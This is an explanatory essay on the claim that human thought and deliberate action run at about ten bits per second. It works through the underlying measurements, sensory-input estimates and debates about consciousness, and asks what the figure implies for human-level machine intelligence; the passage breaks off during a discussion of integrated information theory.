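# Does the Ten-Bits-per-Second Limit on Human Thought Matter for Human-Level Machine Intelligence?

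## What an information rate is, and what the question asks

The human senses take in data much faster than human behaviour puts it out. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in the journal Neuron in December 2024, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the senses take in about 10⁹ (one billion) bits per second, while deliberate behaviour puts out about 10. They call the ratio, about 100 million, the "sifting number". Markus Meister is a professor of biology at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and Jieyu Zheng was a graduate student in his laboratory. In a Caltech press release, *Thinking Slowly*, Meister speaks of a trillion bits of intake, but the paper's figure is a billion.

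One can draw opposite lessons for artificial intelligence from this contrast. Perhaps general intelligence needs only a very narrow channel, since people manage with one. Or perhaps the brain does something behind that channel that machines would have to copy. To weigh either lesson, we need to know what a rate in bits per second measures, because "information" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech.

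### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. One toss of a fair coin yields one bit. Two tosses have four possible outcomes and yield two bits, and in general a choice among N equally likely possibilities yields log₂ N bits. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, preferred the logarithm partly because it makes amounts of information add up. Two punched cards hold twice as much information as one, although the number of possible patterns is squared.

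Zheng and Meister illustrate the unit with the game Twenty Questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million (2²⁰) items. If the guesser wins routinely, the other player must be choosing from about a million things in the few seconds allowed for thinking of one. That is 20 bits over a few seconds, or 10 bits per second at most.

Possibilities are seldom equally likely, however. A letter *q* in an English text leaves little doubt about the next letter. Shannon's measure of uncertainty, the entropy, allows for this by weighting each possibility by its probability:

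H(A) = −Σ p(aᵢ) log₂ p(aᵢ)

A is the set of possible actions (or letters, or coin-toss outcomes), and p(aᵢ) is the probability of the i-th one. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its tosses are more predictable, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

English text carries much less information per character than it would if all characters were equally likely. With 26 letters and a space, equally likely characters would each carry log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage from the letters before it, and used their success to bound the entropy. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gives Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character and argues from simulations that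 the true value is 1.1 or less.

Researchers now run the same guessing game with language models. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran a model over 925 stories from Reddit and recorded the probability it gave to each actual next word or word fragment. Their result converts to about 3.7 bits per fragment. At three to four characters per fragment, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which agrees well with Shannon's estimate.

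The value depends on the kind of text and on how much of it the reader has already seen. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that web text keeps getting more predictable as a model reads more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poems carried more information per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles. "One bit per character" is therefore an approximate figure for ordinary prose, and it assumes a reader who already knows a good deal of the text.

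### The typist

Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist who copies a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which is 2 words per second. With 5 characters to a word and 1 bit to a character, the calculation is:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

A string of ten characters drawn from 27 symbols could take some 200 trillion forms. Meister put the number of strings that the typist might produce in the next second at around 1,000 in an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*. That is about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The number is so much smaller than 200 trillion because English follows regular patterns. These patterns also help the typist, and Zheng and Meister note that typing speed drops sharply when the characters are random.

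Entropy alone would be a poor measure of performance, because a monkey at the keyboard also produces unpredictable text. The quantity that matters is the mutual information between the actions and their context:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

C is the context, which includes the task and everything the person has done up to now. The second term, H(A|C), is the uncertainty about the actions that remains for an observer who knows that context:

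H(A|C) = −Σ p(a,c) log₂ p(a|c)

The sum runs over all pairs of an action and a context, and p(a|c) is the probability of an action given the context. If the typist makes no mistakes, an observer with the manuscript can predict every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and all the entropy of the typing counts as information. The monkey's typing has a high H(A), but the manuscript does not help predict it, so H(A|C) is just as high and the mutual information is zero. For a careless typist, the mutual information is between zero and H(A).

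The figure of 1 bit per character holds only for an observer who has read the text so far. Someone who saw isolated one-second snippets of typing would face more than twice the uncertainty, since Shannon's earlier estimate, which covered patterns of up to eight letters, was about 2.3 bits per letter. The typist's 10 bits per second are therefore the information that new keystrokes add to the text already on the page, and the formula gives that figure only if H(A) is read this way.

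The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Shannon's range for English would put the same typist anywhere between 6 and 13 bits per second. Most people also type far more slowly. The New York Times (2024) reports that a Finnish analysis of 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers found an average of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same arithmetic. Zheng and Meister regard many of their numbers as rough estimates, probably accurate to within a factor of two, and an error of that size hardly matters beside a ratio of 100 million.

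An information rate also depends on the material a person is given. A typist copying a manuscript that repeats a single letter conveys almost nothing, however fast she types. Information theory therefore distinguishes the rate of a channel from its capacity. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives Shannon's definitions, in which the rate is the mutual information divided by the time taken, and the capacity is the highest value this rate can reach. Calling ten bits per second a limit is a claim about capacity. According to Zheng and Meister, people approach this limit in professional work such as typing or under competitive pressure, and stay well below it for most of the day. Other activities have to be measured to find out whether they give a similar number.

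### Why the measure needs a task

The formulas require a list of distinct actions, but no natural list exists. Suppose an observer wants the entropy of everything a person does in one second, including scratching a toe. The observer could record the toe's position in centimetres or in microns. A finer measurement distinguishes more actions and so gives a higher entropy, and the formulas don't determine how fine the measurement should be.

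Zheng and Meister answer this by first fixing a task. If the task is to copy a manuscript, pressing two different keys counts as two different actions, because the keys produce different texts. Keystrokes of 91 and 92 milliseconds count as the same action, because they produce the same text and the typist most likely did not intend the difference. The force of the keystroke does not matter for the same reason. The typist's yawns and blinks are partly predictable and would add at most a tiny fraction to the total.

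*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, applies the rule to the Rubik's cube. A skilled solver chooses a few times per second which face to turn or which learned sequence to start. Each turn also takes finger positioning, grip control and correction by touch, but these add no bits because they carry out a choice the solver has already made. The low figure is thus compatible with very intricate activity in the muscles and nerves, because it excludes most of that activity by design.

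Which details of a movement count toward the information rate depends on the task. The force of a keystroke doesn't affect a typist's text, but it would count for a pianist, whose audience can hear it. Zheng and Meister exclude dancing and dreaming because a rate can't be defined without a criterion of success. Jiang adds that the existing estimates all come from behaviour that passes through a natural body, and that the size of any faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head therefore remains an open empirical question.

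The measure also does not reflect importance or difficulty. A verdict of guilty or not guilty carries at most one bit, however long the jury deliberated. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review, cites Shannon's "bandwagon" editorial, in which he warned against applying his theory too loosely. The theory deals with the whole set of messages that might have been sent, while researchers who study the mind usually care about the content of a particular message.

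Information throughput (throughput for short) is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person or machine selects its task-relevant actions from the possible ones. Zheng and Meister chose this kind of measure because it puts neurons, animals, people and machines on one scale.

### The outer brain and the inner brain

Zheng and Meister take the gap between intake and throughput as a sign that the brain works in two modes, which they assign to an "outer brain" and an "inner brain". The outer brain consists of the fast, parallel systems for sensation and movement, which deal with many millions of receptors and muscle fibres at once. The inner brain is the slow system that decides what to do by combining goals and memories with a stream of data reduced to the few bits that currently matter. It must stay flexible because goals can change from one moment to the next.

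Zheng uses a cocktail party as an example in Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, an article in Caltech's magazine. A guest's outer brain lets her see, smell and hear the whole room in a general way, but she can follow only one conversation.

The outer brain includes the primary visual cortex, which analyses the image from the eyes. The inner brain includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which researchers associate with planning and decisions. Both areas are parts of the cortex, the folded sheet that covers the brain, so the names "outer" and "inner" do not refer to surface and depth. Each area contains about a billion neurons. Meister sees a good reason for so many in the visual cortex, because it processes thousands of places in an image separately. He told The Transmitter that there is no useful theory of why the prefrontal cortex needs a billion.

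"Inner brain" is thus a hypothesis about how the brain is organised, and one could reject it while accepting the measurements. A more neutral term is "slow channel", meaning the stage of human cognition whose throughput researchers have measured at roughly 5 to 50 bits per second, depending on the activity.

### Three questions about machines

Human-level machine intelligence means machine ability that matches people's across the range of cognitive tasks. A program that plays chess better than any person does not qualify if chess is all it can do. The machine does not have to be conscious or resemble a brain internally. It also does not have to work at any particular speed, except where a task has its own deadline, as driving and conversation do.

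There are three questions about such a machine: whether it is possible, what design it would need, and how fast it would run. Answering one need not answer the others. A simple program that copies a text file at a million characters per second has a throughput of about a million bits per second, by the typist's arithmetic, but it has no general intelligence. A machine that could do everything people do, but took ten times as long on tasks without a deadline, would be slow, but it would largely show that human-level machine intelligence is possible.

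Zheng and Meister write mostly about speed when they discuss machines. They note that organisers of matches between people and programs in the video game StarCraft limit the programs to a rate of action that humans can sustain. They also anticipate roads rebuilt for machines that think at kilobits per second. They do make a claim about what is possible when they say they expect machines to excel at every human task, but they base it on the growth of computing power, not on the ten-bit figure.

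The figure seems to offer a lesson about design, and this is also where it has puzzled people most. Frederick Eberhardt, a philosopher at Caltech, told Neith that AI systems process vastly more than ten bits per second and their developers always want more computing power, yet he considered the results only a glimmer of human thought. He was judging the systems of the time. Whether or not he was right, there is still a puzzle about how a slow channel, a huge brain and general intelligence fit together, and the two arguments about design resolve it in opposite ways.

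According to the sufficiency argument, a machine does not need high bandwidth to reach human-level intelligence. People have general intelligence, and their deliberate behaviour passes through a channel of about ten bits per second, so a channel that slow is enough for general intelligence.

The replication argument is that the brain uses billions of neurons to produce those ten bits per second, far more than choosing so few bits seems to need, so the neurons must be doing something essential that nobody has yet identified. On this argument, a machine would have to copy the way brains compute to match people.

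## The measurements behind ten bits per second

Both arguments start from the rate of ten bits per second. The figure is based on some seventy years of measurements, from laboratory experiments on reaction time to world records in memory contests. Some of these measurements give values four or five times higher, and estimates of what the senses take in differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Lamps and targets

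Psychologists began to measure human performance in bits within a few years of Shannon's theory. In 1952 W. E. Hick had people watch a set of lamps that flashed in random order and press the matching key for each. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, which he varied from two to ten. Doubling the number of lamps adds one bit to the choice, so each bit took about the same time. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953 and expressed the choices directly in bits. Zheng and Meister report the average over his thousands of trials as 5 bits per second. At that rate a choice among eight lamps, which is 3 bits, takes 0.6 seconds. Later experiments of this kind gave rates from a few bits per second to ten.

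Psychologists call this relation Hick's law. Reaction times follow it less closely after long practice, with very large sets of signals, or when each response matches its signal naturally. So the figure of 5 bits per second applies to people following a fairly new and arbitrary rule.

Hick kept the movement simple and varied the choice. Paul Fitts did the reverse in 1954. His subjects moved their forearms as fast as they could between small target areas, in four different tasks, and he measured how difficult each movement was with an index in bits:

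ID = log₂(2A/W)

Fitts's index of difficulty is log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. A target 2 centimetres wide at a distance of 16 centimetres has an index of 4 bits, and halving its width raises the index to 5. Fitts divided the index by the movement time to get a rate in bits per second. His practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits per second at best in all four tasks, in bursts of about 15 to 20 seconds. *Information Capacity of Discrete Motor Responses* (Fitts and Peterson, 1964) extended the result from repeated movements to single ones. The correlation between the index and the movement time was above 0.99 over indices from 2.6 to 7.6 bits.

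Fitts's bits differ somewhat from the typist's because they measure the precision of a movement rather than count alternative messages. The 2 in his formula also adds one bit to every movement. Someone who makes 2.5 four-bit movements per second therefore scores 10 bits per second, of which 2.5 come from the added bit. Ordinary computer users score lower than Fitts's subjects. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports average mouse throughput between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second.

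Hick and Fitts both concluded that the rate stays roughly constant as a task gets harder. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, tested this with a continuous task. Eleven people used a joystick to follow a target that moved along a line, and its path was more predictable in some conditions than in others. A person who can predict the path needs little new information from the eyes, so Lam and Zénon wanted to count only the information that people processed in real time. They used the fact that the hand can't react to the target immediately. For ten of the eleven people the delay was about 230 to 270 milliseconds. Their measure was:

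I_FB = I(Yₜ ; Xₜ₋d, Xₜ₋d₋₁ | Yₜ₋d, Yₜ₋d₋₁, Yₜ₋₁)

X is the position of the target, Y is the position the person steers to, and d is the delay. The formula gives the information that the target's position one delay ago adds about the hand's current position, beyond what the hand's past positions provide. Multiplying this by the 60 samples per second gave between 1 and 12 bits per second, with higher rates for less predictable targets.

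Lam and Zénon conclude that people spend effort where it improves their performance, which seems to contradict Hick's law. Their result is still consistent with a ceiling, since people may not need their full capacity to follow an easy target, and the highest rates agree well with Fitts's. Hick's broader idea of a human "channel" also has recent defenders. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* presents a model in which neurons transmit information through their firing rates, and response times in its simulations grow in proportion to the information. The model shows that such a channel is possible in principle, but a simulation can't establish that brains work this way.

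### From Zimmermann's table to Zheng and Meister's

In the 1980s the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann compared how much information the senses take in with how much people consciously process. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of research on language and perception, gives his figures. Vision takes in 10⁷ bits per second, touch 10⁶, hearing and smell 10⁵ each, and taste 10³. The total is about 11 million bits per second, while conscious processing handles at most about 40, a ratio of about 280,000 to 1. The Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders later popularized these figures.

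The figure of 40 bits per second is older than the table. According to *Vision* (2025), researchers found in the 1950s that people can recognise only about 40 bits of visual information per second, out of about one megabyte per second that the retina sends to the brain. A megabyte is 8 million bits, so the ratio of input to output is 200,000. Zheng and Meister's "sifting number" is several hundred times larger than either of these ratios because they estimate an output about four times lower and an input about a hundred times higher.

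Their survey began with doubt about the low output. Zheng told Neith that she didn't believe the figure at first and went through the literature of the past century, where she kept finding rates close to ten. Zheng and Meister collected twelve activities, which appear here in order of their rates:

| Activity | Time scale | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
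| Choosing a response to a signal | minutes | about 5 |
| Tetris | minutes | about 7 |
| Typing English | minutes to hours | 10 |
| StarCraft | minutes | 10 |
| Aimed movements in the laboratory | about 15 seconds | 10–12 |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | 12.78 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | minutes to hours | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | minutes | 28–45 |
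| Speech in 17 languages | under 1 minute | 39 |
| Recognising objects | half a second | 30–50 |

Nine of the twelve values are within about a factor of two of 10 bits per second. The median is about 11, using the midpoint of each range.

Both video-game entries need correcting. For StarCraft, Zheng and Meister start in their appendix from professionals who reach 1,000 actions per minute in intense battles, or 16.7 per second. They assume that each action carries 1 bit, the same as a letter of English, which gives 16.7 bits per second, but the table has 10. Neither number is a measurement, because the 1 bit per action is assumed. Zheng and Meister call that assumption generous because players keep using the same few keys and often repeat the same command.

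The Tetris figure has a bigger problem. The appendix assumes at most 36 placements for a piece (4 orientations in 9 positions) and 3 to 4 pieces per second for the best players, and gives about 7 bits per second. But a choice among 36 equally likely placements is 5.2 bits, and 3 to 4 such choices per second make 16 to 21 bits. One gets 7 by multiplying 36 by the number of pieces per second before taking the logarithm, when the multiplication should come after. The corrected figure is an upper bound, because a good player seriously considers only a few of the 36 placements. Putting it in the table would raise the median only to about 12.

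### Cubes, cards and binary digits

The records in the table are useful because they involve random material, such as a scrambled cube or a shuffled deck, so nobody has to estimate how predictable it is, as they would with text.

In January 2023 the American teenager Tommy Cherry solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds. Competitors first inspect the cube, then put on the blindfold and solve it from memory, and Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds on the inspection. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵. (The preprint of Zheng and Meister's paper misprints the exponent as 16, but its 65 bits are right.) The calculation is:

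65 bits / 5.5 s = 11.8 bits/s

That is the rate for taking in the cube. Cherry then turned it in the remaining 7.3 seconds, at about 9 bits per second. A typist reads and types at the same time, so her 10 bits per second covers both. Cherry took in the cube before turning it, so his rate over the whole attempt was only about 5 bits per second.

In the memory contest called Speed Cards, competitors look through a shuffled deck for as long as they like and must later recall the exact order. A deck of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶. The 2018 record holder needed 12.74 seconds:

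226 bits / 12.74 s = 17.7 bits/s

In "5 Minute Binary", competitors study pages of random zeros and ones for five minutes and then have fifteen minutes to write down what they remember. Each digit is one bit, and the record is 1,467 correct digits:

1,467 bits / 300 s = 4.9 bits/s

These records might measure memory more than perception. Zheng and Meister raise this concern about the cube, which the solver has to remember for some ten seconds. They answer that card memorisers have to hold the deck for much longer, because recall begins five minutes after they first see it, yet their rate is no lower. This suggests that the length of storage matters little. But both tasks also require getting what is seen into memory, and the comparison doesn't separate that step from seeing. If that step takes most of the time, both rates will be low for the same reason. The binary and card records also differ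 by a factor of 3.6, although both involve memorising random symbols, so the material and the length of the effort clearly make a difference.

People with photographic memory, if they exist, would be an exception to this pattern. Zheng and Meister argue that such people would win every memory contest, but the champions' rates remain close to ten bits per second. They discuss one contrary report, from 1970, in which a single subject viewed two patterns of 100 × 100 random dots on different days, for two minutes each, and claimed to merge them in her mind into one image with depth. Memorising 10,000 dots in two minutes would take 83 bits per second, which Zheng and Meister round to 100, but no supporting report has appeared since.

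"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" also considers Stephen Wiltshire, an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Suppose he drew 1,000 buildings correctly after 45 minutes in the air, and each had one of 1,000 possible styles. He would have taken in about 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. The drawings seem to contain far more information, but an artist can supply plausible windows and roofs from general knowledge.

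Meister told The Transmitter that perception runs at about the same rate as movement, so slow fingers or a slow larynx can't be holding back a faster mind. Blindfolded cube solvers tend to split their time about equally between looking and turning, which supports his claim. If the hands were much slower than the eyes, turning would take up most of the attempt. Brain implants that bypass the hands could in theory test this directly, but they are still too slow. Zheng and Meister cite one that decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes attempted speech at 62 words per minute, about half the typist's speed.

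### The higher values

Estimates for speech, reading and object recognition are all around 30 to 50 bits per second, but the calculations behind them are less reliable than those for cubes and cards.

Coupé and colleagues published the speech figure in 2019. They multiplied the information in a syllable by the number of syllables per second in recordings of 17 languages. Languages with less information per syllable were spoken faster, so the product was about 39 bits per second for all of them. Zheng and Meister point out that this number still contains much of the redundancy of language, as Coupé and colleagues acknowledge. At the typist's 1 bit per character and 5 characters per word, 39 bits per second would require 468 words a minute, but the recommended speed for an English narrator is 160 words a minute, which gives the 13 bits per second that the table lists for listening. Much of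 the difference between speaking and listening in the table therefore comes from how researchers count information.

The speech figure of 39 bits per second also leaves out intonation, emotion and the speaker's identity, as Xie and Alanwar note. These would matter for an actor, though hardly for someone dictating a letter.

Zheng and Meister estimate the information rate of reading from eye movements. The eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in 7 to 9 letters, which gives 28 to 45 bits per second at one bit per letter. This equals about 340 to 540 words a minute. Xie and Alanwar cite an average of 238 words a minute for adults reading non-fiction, or only 20 bits per second. The estimate from eye movements is too high for ordinary reading, probably because it assumes that every pause of the eye covers new letters and that the jumps between pauses take no time. Skilled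 skimmers reach 700 words a minute, or nearly 60 letters per second, but understand less of the text.

The value for object recognition comes from an experiment that George Sziklai published in 1956. He showed 50 people a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most people recognised two, and only one person managed three. Sziklai treated each answer as a choice from about 1,000 nouns that one can draw. Zheng and Meister write that each named object is worth 20 bits, but a choice from 1,000 is only about 10. Their average of 40 bits per second is right for the people who recognised two objects:

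2 × 10 bits / 0.5 s = 40 bits/s

By the same calculation, a person who recognised one object scored 20 bits per second. But the half second is only how long the drawings were visible, and the brain can keep processing an image after it disappears. If identifying the two objects took a full second, the rate would be 20 bits per second. Sziklai's subjects also saw only one frame at a time, and people can work faster in a short burst than they could for a full minute.

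Even with these corrections, reading and recognition remain about twice as fast as typing. Unlike the memory contests, they don't require people to reproduce the material exactly. People may therefore take in information somewhat faster than they can store it or act on it, although this difference is small compared with the gap between either rate and the rate of sensory input.

### What the senses take in

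Zheng and Meister's input figure of a billion bits per second comes from the cones, the light-sensitive cells of the retina that people use in daylight. A cone responds to light with a voltage that varies over a range of about 100 millivolts, with random noise of about 1 millivolt. The voltage can change about 20 times per second. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which such a noisy signal can carry information:

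C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the bandwidth of the signal, here 20 per second, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Power is proportional to the square of voltage, so S/N is 100², or 10,000. Its base-2 logarithm is about 13.3, so one cone has a capacity of roughly 20 × 13.3, or 270, bits per second. The roughly 6 million cones in one eye have a combined capacity of 1.6 billion bits per second.

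This figure is a capacity, and the cones would reach it only if the light on each of them changed rapidly and independently of the light on its neighbours. Real scenes are much more regular. Neighbouring patches of a blue sky look alike, and most of what is in view now was there a tenth of a second ago. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that a light-sensitive cell conveys little when the light varies slowly and weakly. But they compare the full capacity of the cones with a typing rate from which they have already removed the predictability of English. A consistent comparison would allow for predictability on both sides. If the typing rate did not allow for it, and the typist's 27 symbols were treated as equally likely, her ten keystrokes a second would carry about 48 bits per second, and the ratio of cone capacity to typing rate would fall by a factor of nearly five.

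One can also measure the input after the retina has processed it. The optic nerve carries this information along about a million fibres, in brief electrical pulses called spikes. Zheng and Meister estimate about 2 bits per spike and an average of 50 spikes per second in each fibre under particularly strong stimulation. That gives a capacity of at most 100 million bits per second, so the retina must discard or compress more than nine-tenths of what the cones can register.

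Koch and colleagues obtained a lower value by recording from seven types of the retinal cells whose fibres form the optic nerve in guinea pigs. According to Xie and Alanwar, they estimated about 875,000 bits per second for the whole retina. Scaling this up to the million fibres of a human eye gives roughly 10⁷ bits per second, in line with Zimmermann's value for vision. That is about 10 bits per second per fibre on average, compared with the capacity of 100 that Zheng and Meister estimate. The scaling assumes that human cells behave much like guinea pig cells.

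The ratio of input to output depends heavily on which of these figures one uses:

| Where the input is counted | Input (bits per second) | Ratio to an output of 10 | Ratio to an output of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye, capacity | 1.6 billion | 160 million | 40 million |
| Optic nerve, capacity | up to 100 million | up to 10 million | up to 2.5 million |
| Optic nerve, scaled from guinea pig recordings | about 10 million | about 1 million | about 250,000 |

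Zheng and Meister's ratio of 100 million comes from the first row, with the input rounded to a billion. In their reply about photographic memory they call the gap "million-fold", which is closer to the last row. Counting at the cones is right for measuring how much the whole visual system, including the retina, reduces its input, while the optic nerve is the better place to measure what the brain has to select from, since the brain never receives the information the retina discards.

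The other senses would hardly change these ratios, although researchers know their rates less well than vision's. For hearing, Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate from the 1950s of about 8,000 bits per second and a recent one of 705,600. The recent figure is the data rate of one channel of a compact disc, a recording format good enough for the ear, rather than a measurement of the ear itself. For touch, Zimmermann's million bits per second is still the only overall estimate.

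### How far the figure can be trusted

The typist's ten bits depend on the predictability of English. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Xie and Alanwar cite, puts the intake of language at under 12 bytes (96 bits) per second. He counts each character as a full byte of stored text. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, the same text would carry under 12 bits per second, which is the right number for throughput. Tasks with random digits, cards and cubes yield 5 to 18 bits per second without any assumption about language, so the ten-bit figure doesn't rest on Shannon's estimate alone.

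The selection of tasks is a weaker point. Zheng and Meister give no rule for including a study, and their table mixes world champions with ordinary volunteers. The memory and cube records are the best of many attempts by a handful of people after years of training, and most people would score well below them. On the other hand, the table leaves out activities such as piano playing, where the rate could be higher. The agreement around ten bits per second therefore depends partly on which people and activities are in the table. The agreement is still striking, because tasks as different as aiming a hand and memorising cards have rates within a factor of two of each other.

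Zheng and Meister reply that errors of a factor of two hardly matter, which is true for the gap between sensory input and behavioural output. Even with the lowest input estimate, 10⁷ bits per second, and an output of 50, the ratio is 200,000, and no correction to the typing speed or the entropy of English could close it. The reply doesn't support the specific figure of ten bits per second, since speech and typing differ by a factor of four in Zheng and Meister's own table. The size of the gap is also uncertain by far more than a factor of two, because measuring input at the optic nerve instead of the cones changes it a hundredfold.

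Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, described the limit to Scientific American as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation", which is about as precise as the evidence allows. For deliberate tasks, excluding the unconscious control of movement, all the measurements fall between 5 and 50 bits per second. Ten is a fair round number for tasks in which people must act on information or reproduce it exactly, and 20 to 40 is more realistic for reading and recognition. The measurements are too imprecise to support an argument that works at 10 bits per second but fails at 50.

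## Whether the slow channel is consciousness, and what it leaves out

The experiments behind the ten-bit figure recorded what people did, such as the keys they pressed and the cards they recalled. Writers often go further and describe the figure as the bandwidth of consciousness. Xie and Alanwar report Zimmermann's 40 bits per second as a rate of "conscious processing". In the Caltech press release, Meister says people use their ten bits to perceive the world around them as well as to make decisions. If so, someone looking at a landscape takes in about as much information each second as a typist produces, even though she seems to see much more.

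### Access and experience

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1995 that the word "consciousness" covers two different things. Conscious access is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. Experience is how things look, sound or feel to someone. In one of Block's examples, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a drill outside has been running for some time. Block says she heard the noise all along but had conscious access to it only from noon.

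Zheng and Meister don't separate conscious experience from conscious access when they discuss the objection that their low rate counts only what people can "consciously experience and access". Strictly speaking, throughput measures neither. A practised typist doesn't attend to each keystroke, so she may never have conscious access to some of the information in her typing. Someone who sits still and plans a letter has conscious access to a lot of information while her throughput is zero.

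Still, people have to use what they perceive in a deliberate task, so throughput and access are closely related there. The measurements are therefore reasonable evidence that access is narrow. They are evidence about experience only if people experience nothing beyond what they can access at the time. Some theories assume this, including global workspace theory, which explains consciousness as the broadcasting of a small store of information to many specialised processes in the brain. Block denies it, and his best-known evidence comes from an experiment on memory for letters.

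### Sperling's letters

George Sperling published the experiment in 1960 as *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*. He flashed a grid of letters for a twentieth of a second and asked people to report as many as they could. They managed four or five, even when the grid held twelve, and often insisted they had seen more than they could report.

Sperling then asked for only one row. Immediately after the letters disappeared he played a high, medium or low tone, which told the person to report the top, middle or bottom row. With three rows of four letters, people got about three letters right in whichever row the tone indicated. They didn't know in advance which row it would be, so they must have had about three letters available from each:

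3 rows × 3 letters per row = 9 letters out of 12

The average was 9.1. When the tone was delayed by a second, people did hardly better than when reporting the whole grid.

In *Consciousness, Accessibility, and the Mesh between Psychology and Neuroscience* (2007), Block argued from such results that experience "overflows" access, since people experienced most of the letters in detail but had access to only a few. People say they saw all the letters, and the results with the tone show that detailed information about most of them remained after the display had gone. Yet they can report only four or five, because reporting some letters uses up the time and memory they would need for the others.

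The weak step is inferring that people experienced the information because it was present. Perhaps they experienced the grid only vaguely, as full of letters, and the identities of most letters remained unconscious until the tone directed attention to one row. Sperling's data fit both descriptions, since the only evidence about what people experienced is what they said afterwards.

### Summaries and expectations

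Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher developed the vaguer description in *What Is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* (2016). They accept that people see more than the handful of objects they can attend to or remember, but argue that much of the rest consists of summary statistics. At a glance, a person can judge the average size of a set of circles, the general expression of a crowd, or whether a scene is a beach or a street, without registering each circle or face. Such a summary covers the whole visual field, so nothing seems to be missing, and it takes far less information than a list of the parts.

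Expectation supplies more of the detail people think they see. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider tested this in *Perceptual Illusions in Brief Visual Presentations* (2009) with a version of Sperling's task. They put distorted letters, such as rotated or mirrored ones, in parts of the grid that people didn't have to report. Participants still tended to believe they had seen only ordinary letters. So when Sperling's subjects said they had seen all the letters, they may have been partly reporting what they expected to see.

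Zheng and Meister go further and call the sense of rich detail an illusion, known technically as "subjective inflation". The eye resolves fine detail and colour well only near the centre of gaze. A reader who fixes on one letter of a page can recognise only a few letters on either side. The page still looks sharp throughout, because any part becomes sharp as soon as the eye moves there. They also suggest asking the guests at a dinner party to close their eyes and describe the scene, and they cite research on inattentional blindness, including an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in which about half the viewers failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit while counting basketball passes.

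These tests show different things. The drop in resolution away from the centre of gaze limits what the eye sends to the brain, so it limits experience under any theory of consciousness. The dinner party mostly tests memory. A guest who can't say what colour her neighbour's shirt was may have seen the colour and forgotten it, or never stored it. The gorilla is harder for Block to explain, since viewers were looking at the scene when they missed it, but a defender of overflow can say that they saw a dark shape without recognising it as a gorilla.

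One can estimate how large the overflow would be if Block were right about Sperling's letters. Sperling used consonants, and a choice among 20 consonants carries 4.3 bits. The nine available letters held about 39 bits, against 19 for the four or five that people could report. If people took in 39 bits each time their eyes came to rest, at four or five pauses a second, the rate would be between 150 and 200 bits per second. That is several times the rate of the slow channel and still about 50,000 times less than the lowest estimate for the optic nerve. The estimate covers only the identity of the letters, and someone who experiences every shade and contour of the display would experience more. Nobody has a way to measure how much more, because any test would again have to rely on access.

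A machine doesn't have to be conscious to match people's abilities, so the dispute over experience has little direct bearing on how to build one. Sperling's result still matters because the slow channel evidently draws on a wider, short-lived store, which a machine built to imitate only the channel would lack. His subjects could choose the right row after the letters had gone because, for a fraction of a second, they held about twice as much as they could report.

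### Experience as a structure

Integrated information theory gives a more radical reason not to measure experience by what people communicate. The theory, originated by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is an attempt to derive the amount and character of an experience from the causal organisation of the system that has it. *Shannon information and integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) contrasts the theory's notion of information with Shannon's, which is the one used in measuring bits per second.

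Zaeemzadeh and Tononi give the example of Alice, who sees a house on fire and texts Bob about it. If Bob thought the chance of such a message was one in a thousand, it carries about ten bits in Shannon's sense, as many as news of an equally unlikely lottery win. Alice's experience contains the outline of the house, the flames, their colours and positions, and all the relations between them. They hold that this structure is the content of her experience, and that Bob can share it only if the message produces a similar structure in his brain.

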